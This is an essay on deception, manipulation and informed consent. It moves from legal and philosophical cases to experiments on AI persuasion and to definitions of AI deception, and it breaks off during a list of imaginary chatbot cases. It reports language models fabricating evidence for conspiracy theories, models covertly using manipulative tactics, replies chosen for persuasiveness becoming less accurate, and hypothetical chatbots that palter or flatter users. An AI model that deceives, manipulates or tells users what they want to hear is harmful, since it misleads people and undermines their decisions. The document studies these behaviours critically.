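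If control is what matters, lies can reduce autonomy to different degrees. George's staff control everything he knows about his kingdom, while a car seller may control one answer about one car, and the buyer can still ask a mechanic to look at it. The smoker's friend controls only the figures, though the smoker based the decision on them. Buss is right that George, the buyer and the smoker all choose what they see as justified. This shows that they deliberated, but it doesn't show that they were free of someone else's control.

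### Consent obtained by lies

Lawyers distinguish between fraud about the nature of an act and fraud about the reasons for doing it. The English case of *Foster v Mackinnon* (1869) concerned the first kind. Someone told an elderly man that a bill of exchange was a guarantee, and he signed the back of it, which would normally make him liable to pay the bill. The court held that his signature did not bind him if he had not been careless, because he never meant to sign that kind of document.

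By contrast, Heather Kesling knew she was buying a car. A buyer can normally cancel a contract if the seller committed fraud about the car's condition, but it remains in force until she does.

Buss describes a problem that fits the elderly man's case. Someone may do one thing because she thinks it is a way of avoiding another, when in fact doing the first *is* doing the second. In a sense, she then hasn't authorised what she is doing. The man had authorised himself to sign a guarantee, but what he signed was a bill of exchange.

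But it isn't always clear what belongs to the nature of an act. The philosopher Tom Dougherty gives the example of Courtney, who refuses to store anything that a dictator has owned. Candace asks her to store some antique skis without mentioning that they belonged to Stalin. Courtney knows she is agreeing to store skis, but she would say she never agreed to store *Stalin's* skis. She could say the same if Candace had not known whose they were. An honest mistake can therefore put consent in doubt even if nobody has controlled the decision.

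The distinction has led to some disturbing results in criminal law. In *Boro v. Superior Court* (1985), a man posing as a doctor telephoned a woman and told her she had a dangerous disease. He said the cure was either painful, expensive surgery or sex with a donor who had received a serum. She believed she might die and agreed to the sex. A California appeal court held that this was not rape under the law at the time, because she understood the nature of the act and he had deceived her only about the reason for it. California then created a separate offence of obtaining sex through lies intended to cause fear.

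The court's distinction may identify what the woman agreed to, but it is a poor test of whether she was free from control. The caller invented both the danger she thought she was in and the ways she could escape it, much as George's staff invent the problems he tries to solve.

Medical ethicists usually require more for consent than knowing what the act is. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp say that people act autonomously when they act intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and informed consent requires substantial amounts of both. Faden and Beauchamp hold that persuasion is never controlling, coercion always is, and manipulation sometimes is. They count giving people deceptive information as manipulation.

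The surgeon's patient knows she is agreeing to an operation, so in legal terms the surgeon has deceived her only about the reasons for it. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, her consent is still defective in two ways, because she misunderstands her chances and the surgeon has used that misunderstanding to control her choice. If he had honestly repeated a misprint from a medical journal, her consent would have only the first defect.

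Their account therefore answers the puzzle about the two smokers. Both misunderstand the risks equally, but only one is under someone else's control. Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish autonomous authorisation from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. A hospital could properly accept the form signed by the patient who relied on the misprint, even though she hadn't understood her chances.

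### Who is answerable for the result?

Burnell and Reeve hold that manipulation, unlike persuasion, transfers responsibility for the target's choice to the manipulator. A persuader may want a particular outcome, but the target's decision "remains his own". They make this point against Alan Ware, who included responsibility for the results in his definition of manipulation. They think Ware confuses condemning a method with holding someone responsible for its results. For example, we blame people for trying to manipulate someone even if they fail.

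Suppose the smoker spends her savings on a clinic to help her quit. On Burnell and Reeve's view, she is responsible for the expense if her friend misremembered the figures, but he is responsible if he distorted them. This seems fair for compensation, but "transfer" suggests that the target's share of responsibility shrinks as the manipulator's grows, and this needn't happen. Iago and Othello, for example, are both responsible for Desdemona's death.

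Othello is still responsible for killing Desdemona, because adultery would not have justified it. A deceived person has a better excuse if their action would have been reasonable had the lie been true. The car buyer and the surgeon's patient have this excuse.

They could lose some of it through carelessness. Weimer thinks George could still have ruled autonomously if he had lacked information only because he hadn't read the reports available to him. He would have to answer for his neglect, and if his staff had also lied to him, they would have to answer for lying. Ware also makes an exception when the target is negligent.

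According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Todd Long is one of the few writers who have compared everyday manipulation with the cases in debates about free will, where a manipulator reprograms most or all of someone's mind. Long has written about "information manipulation", in which the manipulator works through what the target is told. His earlier paper *Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness, Moral Responsibility, and Manipulation* takes its title from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that a person has the control needed for moral responsibility if she acts from a mechanism that is her own and responds suitably to reasons.

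Deceived people can easily meet this condition. The car buyer would have walked away if she had heard about the breakdowns, so her decision was responsive to reasons. If she isn't to blame for buying a bad car, that is because she couldn't reasonably have known about the breakdowns, and Fischer and Ravizza treat knowledge as a separate requirement for responsibility. She can therefore admit that she chose the car and still insist that the seller pay for the repairs.

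## What do experiments show about AI arguments that rest on false claims?

A philosopher can stipulate that the car buyer would have walked away if she had heard the truth. To find out what real people do, researchers have used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They tell a model to argue for some conclusion, have thousands of people talk to it, check its claims and measure how much people's opinions change. Models are useful for this because they can produce false arguments on demand and the researchers have a record of everything each person read.

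### More claims, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes political conversations with AI persuasive. They involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was trying to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no such conversation.

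The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, including telling the model to use stories or to appeal to the person's moral values. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

The researchers then used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81% of all the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and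 78% were accurate.

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Those conversations contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with the usual 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. A person therefore heard roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7, so the comparison can't show which kind changed her mind.

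Experiments on voters had similar results. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They concluded that the models persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence, not sophisticated psychological techniques. The effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later.

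Some of the models' claims were wrong, and in all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025) that this happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might be different in a real campaign.

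Training can make a model less accurate even when nobody asks it for falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues built a "reward model", an AI system that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. For the open-source chatbots, this added 2.3 points to an estimated average effect of 7.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. By contrast, training the chatbots on transcripts of successful conversations made them more accurate, with no detectable gain in persuasion.

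This is relevant to a common worry about how companies train chatbots. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) warn that training on human feedback may favour answers that match what users already believe over true ones. The result isn't a direct test of this, because the reward model selected replies that would change people's opinions, not replies they would approve of. But it shows that selecting replies for their effect on people can make the replies less accurate.

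### Do the false claims do the persuading?

To test whether false claims make AI arguments more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information. It became no more persuasive. Across their experiments, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. They cautiously suggest that the falsehoods are a by-product of making many claims.

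However, the test was weak because the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) changed the number of false claims much more. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. Each person then talked to a model that argued for or against the theory. Almost all the theories were false.

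One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and supplied fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

The table shows the average results when the models were told to argue for the conspiracy theories. In every row except the third, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence.

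| Model | Share of its supporting claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 3.6% | −14.0 |

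Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its effect by more than half when it argued for conspiracy theories. The same instruction made no significant difference when it argued against them, and belief still fell by 11 points.

In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to support the theory, it did not argue for it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Costello and colleagues think these conversations explain most of the reduction, but judging by their figures, weaker arguments probably mattered at least as much. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of what it had been earlier. If it had always done so, belief would have risen by about 7.6 points (0.64 × 11.9). Weaker arguments therefore account for 4.3 points of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6, and the conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory account for the remaining 3.

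These results seem to conflict with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, but the topics were different. On a political question such as housing policy, either side usually has plenty of true evidence, so a model can replace a false claim with a true one. There is much less true evidence that the government is spraying people to control them. False claims may persuade no better than true ones, but they matter more when the truth offers little support for the conclusion.

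The results for the newer models fit this. Gemini 3 Pro's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6's, but Gemini changed people's beliefs less. This is only loose evidence, since the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories the researchers had told it to support, which is why belief in them fell.

Even when GPT-4o had to be accurate, it made people somewhat more likely to believe the conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues compare this to paltering, because the model could pick suggestive facts and leave out their context. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Fact-checking each sentence wouldn't catch this, or the car seller who mentions only that the car started at −5°F.

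### Are deceptive arguments more persuasive than honest ones?

Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. In the published version of their experiment, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, with or without an explanation, and participants could revise their rating. The researchers used GPT-3, an early language model, to write an honest and a deceptive explanation for every headline.

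An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that deceptive explanations moved people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people who have already judged a headline correctly have more room to change their rating when a deceptive explanation disagrees with them than when an honest one agrees.

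That earlier version also included trivia, and one item was mislabeled. Flight recorders are bright orange, but the researchers classified "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treated an explanation giving the correct color as deceptive. The main results don't depend on this item, but it shows how easily mistakes can get into this kind of material.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correctly answering quiz questions with two possible answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

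| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy from there more than the human persuaders did when arguing for the truth, and lowered it more when arguing for a falsehood.

Truthful arguments worked about twice as well as deceptive ones, relative to the number of answers each could change. Claude's deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 points and its truthful ones raised it by 12.2, but only 29.8% of answers would have been wrong without persuasion. Its truthful arguments therefore corrected about 41% of the wrong answers (12.2 ÷ 29.8), while its deceptive arguments changed about 22% of the right answers to wrong ones (15.1 ÷ 70.2). For the human persuaders, the figures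 are 26% and 11%. The difference may be partly because people who know an answer are harder to persuade than people who are guessing.

In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was no better than the human persuaders overall but was better at deceiving people. This comparison is rougher because the human results came from the first experiment. The human persuaders were ordinary participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, but it studies persuasion on social and political issues, not deception.

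Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure to begin with, which largely avoids the problem of participants having more room to move in one direction than the other. In their first experiment, average belief rose by 13.6 points when GPT-4o supported the conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when it opposed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 16% of people moved at least 40 points toward the truth when the model argued against the theory, while 7% moved that far away from it when the model argued for the theory.

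People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the last experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share them. Among those who heard arguments against a conspiracy theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by at most 8.8 points with any model, and no increase was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may worry about sharing something false. If so, some participants were persuaded enough to change their private rating but not enough to endorse the claim publicly.

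### Do manipulative tactics help?

An AI system can also frighten people or make them feel guilty. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues studied such tactics in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly promoting one option, or read cards with one-sided information. They then gave their final opinion and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

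The researchers gave the model the same hidden goal in two conditions, telling it in one to use manipulative tactics and in the other not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. An AI judge then checked the conversations about public policy for eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of the model's responses when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they had told the model not to deceive.

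More cues did not reliably lead to more success. In the public policy studies, both versions of the model were more effective than the cards on most measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the finance studies, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening opinions people already held, but not at changing their minds or getting them to invest. In the health studies, it was better at changing people's minds, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing opinions.

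Results also varied by individual cue. People were less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

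These studies provide little evidence about false claims in particular. A frightening statement can be true, and the researchers did not check how accurate the model's arguments were. The investment funds and food supplements that participants chose from were also fictitious, so participants couldn't compare what they heard with anything they already knew.

### Weighing reasons, being impressed and trusting the source

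People in these experiments responded to what looked like evidence. In the headline experiment, a false label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They also said they had learned more new information from the arguments for conspiracy theories.

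This doesn't show that they reasoned badly. Someone who hears a dozen relevant claims from a source she has no reason to distrust should usually change her mind, and she can't check all of them during a short conversation. But someone merely impressed by the amount of information might change her mind just as much.

Style may also have contributed. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote about 14. Claude also used more words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", and this difference statistically accounted for a small part of its advantage. Liu and colleagues warn that they only counted words, without examining how the persuaders used them.

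Giving people bad inferences is one way to test whether they weigh reasons. If an explanation only has to look like evidence, one that doesn't support its conclusion should work as well as one that does. Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. This suggests that at least some people noticed the bad inferences, unlike those at the copier, who may have stepped aside as soon as they heard "because".

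The finding is fragile, though. Invalid explanations made no significant difference for true headlines, even though a bad argument should have been less persuasive there too. The experiment also used only 28 headlines with one deceptive explanation each, so the headlines with invalid explanations may themselves have been less believable.

People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly better protected against the deceptive explanations, perhaps because careful thought often can't expose a false premise. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

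In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whichever side the model took. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, told not to fabricate evidence, tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. Such distrust can be sensible, since a biased source may leave out evidence on the other side, but it may also lead people to reject an honest argument.

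The quiz offers the best evidence that people learn whom to trust. Because the persuader argued for the wrong answer half the time, its support for an answer was no evidence that the answer was right. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. At first, they followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than the human persuaders' advice, but Claude's success fell by about one point with each further question.

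Most of this decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When people remained at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their agreement with Claude afterwards fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. They showed no such change after catching a human persuader in the same way. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the AI's arguments once they had seen that it was unreliable. But people could learn this only because they sometimes knew the answer themselves. The car buyer, who hears about only one car, may not learn that the seller is unreliable until the car breaks down.

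People who soon learn that an AI's argument rested on false claims can change their minds quickly. At the end of Costello and colleagues' first experiment, participants who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory read that the AI might have used false or invented information. They then talked to another AI model, which rebutted the false claims one by one. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. We can't tell how much the warning and the rebuttal each contributed. The participants evidently still listened to AI, since they accepted corrections from the second model minutes after learning that the first had probably misled them.

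## How should an AI output that misleads by arguing be classified?

Suppose a company reviews its chatbot's conversations and finds that the chatbot used a false claim to argue someone into a false belief. A reviewer could call this faulty rational persuasion, manipulation, deception or a plain mistake. The label may determine whether the company corrects a fact, retrains the model or asks its lawyers whether it has broken the law. Researchers and regulators have written definitions for classifying such outputs, but the same output often gets different labels under different definitions.

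### Definitions of manipulative output

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, defined two kinds of AI output that are likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive output does this by giving people "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulative output does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to undermine people's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

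Neither definition mentions intention, so a reviewer doesn't have to work out what a model intends. But if a chatbot repeats a misprinted figure from a good reference book, the figure isn't a fact, so the output is rational persuasion only if "trustworthy evidence" can include an error in a trustworthy book. It is manipulation only if an honest error counts as misrepresenting information and makes the person's decision-making worse.

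El-Sayed and colleagues say that deception always circumvents people's rational decision-making. Gorin's arguments make this hard to accept, since a lying car seller relies on the buyer to reason from what he tells her. A safer claim is that a false premise lowers the quality of her decision, which their definition already allows. But then every factual error that matters to a persuasive answer could count as manipulation.

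A later paper by Akbulut and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier one, takes a narrower view. It defines manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, and deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. By this definition, the chatbot with the misprint isn't manipulating anyone. But the paper describes rational persuasion as providing relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and the misprint doesn't fit that description well either. An argument from an unnoticed falsehood has no clear place in either scheme. If a person had made the argument, the good-faith condition would have counted it as rational persuasion, as with Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age.

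The gap also affects measurement. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the AI judge looked for eight cues, some of which involve falsehoods. The fear cue covers made-up dangers, and the false promise cue covers rewards that the speaker can't guarantee and that are very unlikely to arrive. But no cue covers false factual premises in general, or fallacies. A chatbot might trigger the fear cue by inventing a car's history of brake failures, but it would probably trigger no cue by inventing a spotless service record.

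The judge could also flag an honest argument. The researchers define one cue as raising questions about the validity of information from other people or institutions, such as the news media. Someone who correctly points out a newspaper's mistake seems to fit that definition.

The judge has only the text of a conversation, which doesn't directly show whether anything was deliberate. Even the cues it looks for are hard to identify. It was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time on a harder set. In a small comparison, experts agreed with the judge more than with laypeople, but their agreement with the judge was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

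Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, found no dataset that labelled arguments as rational persuasion or manipulation. Kong planned to build one from comments on a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds, with about 1,000 examples of each kind. Kong links rational persuasion to slow, deliberate thinking and manipulation to fast, automatic thinking. Deceptive arguments are hard to classify this way, because someone can think slowly and deliberately about a made-up statistic and still be misled by it.

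### Whose intention?

Most definitions of human deception require an intention to deceive. This requirement is easy to apply when a person uses AI as a tool. If a car dealer loads a false service record into a sales chatbot, the dealer is deceiving customers through it. The chatbot is much like the honest seller who repeats the previous owner's lie.

In some other cases, it is harder to say who intends anything. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes website owners who use software to test several designs and automatically adopt whichever sells the most. That design may trick customers even though the owner never chose to trick them. An AI system could likewise learn to mislead people without anyone asking it to. If manipulation requires an intention to trick someone, and the system has no intentions, then nobody has manipulated the customers.

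In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) describe two ways around the problem. One leaves out the system's mental states and defines deception by false outputs or the false beliefs they cause. The other defines belief and intention by how a system behaves or how its developers trained it. They warn that the first, simpler approach makes it harder to distinguish random errors from falsehoods that respond to rewards or instructions.

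They therefore use the term *strategic deception* for a system that can give true answers when it has an incentive to, but gives deceptive ones when those are rewarded or requested. They still use plain "deception" for any output that induces false beliefs, including hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce without being asked to. They admit that "incidental falsehoods" might be a better name for hallucinations.

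A company can test a chatbot for strategic deception by changing its incentive. Suppose the chatbot reports a car's breakdowns correctly in 97 of 100 conversations when someone asks for the service record, but in only 40 of 100 when it is trying to sell the car. It evidently has access to the right answer, and something about selling changes what it says. If it got the record wrong equally often in both settings, a faulty database would be a more likely explanation. The test helps distinguish these two problems, which need different repairs, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has intentions like a person's.

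Jones and Bergen also list three possible sources of such behaviour. A model may imitate persuasion in its training text, its developers may have rewarded it for persuading people, or it may be following an instruction in the conversation. Knowing the source helps to determine who is responsible. For example, a misleading sales pitch may come from a dealer's instruction to "do whatever it takes to sell the car" rather than from anything the model's developer did.

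### Three definitions of AI deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, whose work Jones and Bergen cite, tried to keep belief and intention in the definition of deception without assuming that AI systems have human minds. They define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. Roughly, a system believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true and would have acted differently on learning that the claim was false. It intends an effect if it acts in order to bring that effect about, so it would not have needed to act that way if the effect had been guaranteed anyway.

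Critics object that language models only learn patterns in text and don't believe or intend anything. But Ward's group can reply that their definition concerns what changes a system's behaviour, and the sales chatbot's behaviour does change. The definition also handles indifference well, because a system only has to lack the belief that its statement is true, rather than believe that it is false. A seller who hasn't opened the service record could meet that condition, as long as he is also trying to make the buyer believe him.

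The behavioural test works less well for errors that training has made consistent. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for telling people that a useless supplement works, until the chatbot treats the claim as true in every setting. By the behavioural test, the chatbot now believes the claim, so it isn't deceiving anyone. The company may be deceiving people, but only if it knew it was rewarding a false claim.

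According to El-Sayed and colleagues, Peter Park and colleagues define AI deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, without requiring the AI itself to believe anything. This covers the supplement chatbot and also misleading people with true statements. Random errors don't count, because they aren't systematic and serve no other outcome. But a single well-planned lie may not be systematic either. Applying the definition also still requires someone to say what the system was pursuing, and the training reward is often the best evidence of that.

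El-Sayed and colleagues adopt this definition, but elsewhere they describe deception more simply, as successfully claiming that false things are true or true things false. Taken literally, that includes honest mistakes and leaves out the car seller who answers a question about problems by describing the cold start. In a footnote, they concede that they are simplifying and cite Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who distinguish speakers who believe a falsehood, speakers who intentionally tell one, and speakers who say something false without premeditation or ill will. They count only intentional falsehoods as deception.

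The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes a test that doesn't depend on the system's aims. He calls an AI statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, which roughly means having the relevant information and enough time to think. He calls it manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. If a chatbot gave a smoker the exaggerated figures that her friend gave her, it would deceive her about the risk but not manipulate her, because she would still choose to quit if she knew the real figures.

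One objection is that this test counts honest mistakes as deception. If Kelvin's argument had come from an AI system, it would have failed the test, however careful the calculation. Tarsney can answer that his test is for AI outputs, which he thinks should meet a stricter standard than people, and that an output can fail it without anyone deserving blame. That is a good reason to have the standard, but perhaps not to call every failure "deception".

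It is also hard to know what someone would believe under better conditions. Researchers can get some idea by giving her more information and seeing whether she changes her mind, as people did in Costello and colleagues' experiment after a second model rebutted the first one's claims. But the second conversation was also an attempt to persuade, and its effect is good evidence only if the corrections were accurate and complete. On moral or political questions, people with all the facts may still disagree about the right conclusion.

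### Indifference to reasons

Klenk agrees that we need a test that doesn't require human intentions, but bases it on why a system uses a particular method of influence. On this view, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. Klenk used to call this "carelessness" but now prefers "indifference", because manipulators often plan carefully.

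For a machine, we can ask what purpose a method serves. A video site influences people manipulatively if it displays a "watch next" button to keep them watching rather than to help them see what is worth watching. In 2024, Klenk treated chatbots that developers tune to persuade people as a future possibility. A year later, Hackenburg and colleagues were using their reward model to pick the most persuasive replies. On Klenk's view, those replies would be manipulative even if every claim in them were true, as with the good advice of Gorin's future liar.

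Klenk accepts that this view may be too broad. A language model produces likely sequences of words and doesn't aim to reveal reasons, so everything it writes to influence people might count as manipulation. The label would then be useless for telling good systems from bad ones. Klenk suggests comparing the actual output with what the system would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that particular user. A difference would be a sign of indifference to revealing reasons.

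This comparison seems useful, but it can miss some of the indifference Klenk wants to catch. Sometimes the best argument is also the most persuasive, so a system that chooses arguments only for their effect will produce the same text as one that chooses them to inform. The comparison shows only whether indifference changed this particular output. We would have to examine the system's training or many other conversations to find out whether it would have used a bad argument just as readily.

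Klenk also criticises definitions that join several criteria with "or", as El-Sayed and colleagues do when they define manipulation as exploiting biases *or* misrepresenting information. Such definitions don't explain what the cases have in common, and the cases may need different remedies. For example, a disclaimer may help against hidden influence but not against pressure. This may matter less to a company that also records which part of the definition an output met.

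Klenk doubts that people are good at spotting manipulation. This is more troubling for companies, because developers often train models on human ratings. If users approve of a fallacy because they don't notice it, asking the same users to flag manipulative answers won't remove the fallacy.

### Legal and company rules

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative and deceptive AI since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that Article 5(1)(a) applies only if several conditions are all met. Someone must market, put into service or use an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must have the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting people's behaviour, and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(a), which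 Kong quotes, also requires that the distortion work by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

The grammar doesn't make clear whether "purposefully" applies to deceptive techniques as well as manipulative ones. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. On that reading, a company could use a deceptive technique without meaning to deceive anyone. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

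Many misleading arguments would still be lawful under this article because they don't cause enough harm. A false figure that leads someone to buy the wrong toaster doesn't meet the test, while invented survival rates that lead a patient to refuse treatment might. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, count manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds. The law's purpose still seems close to theirs, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the underlying goal as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions.

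Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), a company that supplies a general-purpose chatbot should take proportionate measures before releasing it, such as technical safeguards and information for users, if the chatbot may use manipulative or deceptive techniques that are likely to cause significant harm. Businesses that use the system must not bypass those safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is partly why the Commission says that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly. A sales chatbot that the AI Act permits could still break consumer law.

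Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells Claude never to try to create false impressions, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. It allows Claude to change people's minds by legitimate means, such as evidence and well-reasoned arguments. Under the constitution, a persuasive essay that a user requests doesn't count as lying, because both the user and Claude know that Claude isn't speaking for itself. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant that, by default, it should not mislead users through intentional falsehoods or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

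Both companies thus forbid paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, as well as lying. But their honesty rules depend on what the model is trying to do. A hallucinated study breaks a rule about accuracy, and it breaks the rule against deception only if we can say the model meant to mislead.

### Five checks

A reviewer who has to choose a single label must answer several different questions at once. It is easier to answer them separately.

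- **Are the premises true?** A fact-checker can often settle this from the transcript. Jones and Bergen caution that views about what is true change and that people dispute them, so the reviewer should note which source she relied on and when.
- **Do the premises support the conclusion?** She should suppose for a moment that they are true, and ask how strongly they would then support it.
- **What did the system leave out?** She needs to know what information it had and what the person would have expected it to mention.
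- **What did the system represent or aim at?** The evidence includes its instructions, its training rewards, any reasoning it wrote before answering, and tests like the one that compares selling with simply answering a question.
- **How did the person come to believe the conclusion?** She may have weighed the argument, trusted the system or already wanted to believe it. Asking her helps, and so does showing other people the same argument without the suspect claim.

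Four imaginary outputs show how the answers can come apart.

A 68-year-old man asks a health chatbot whether strength training would help him avoid falls. The chatbot gives him a fair answer, covers the risks and suggests seeing a doctor, but it also cites a 412-participant trial that never took place.

A car dealer's AI sales agent has the full service record of the car that twice failed to start. The dealer has told it not to say anything false and has trained it to maximise completed sales. When a buyer asks about problems, it replies that the car started last week at −5°F.

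A woman tells a chatbot that she took a herbal remedy and her cold was gone a week later. She asks whether the remedy cured her. The chatbot says that it must have, because she recovered after taking it. Its developer trained it on users' ratings, and users had given higher ratings to answers that agreed with them.

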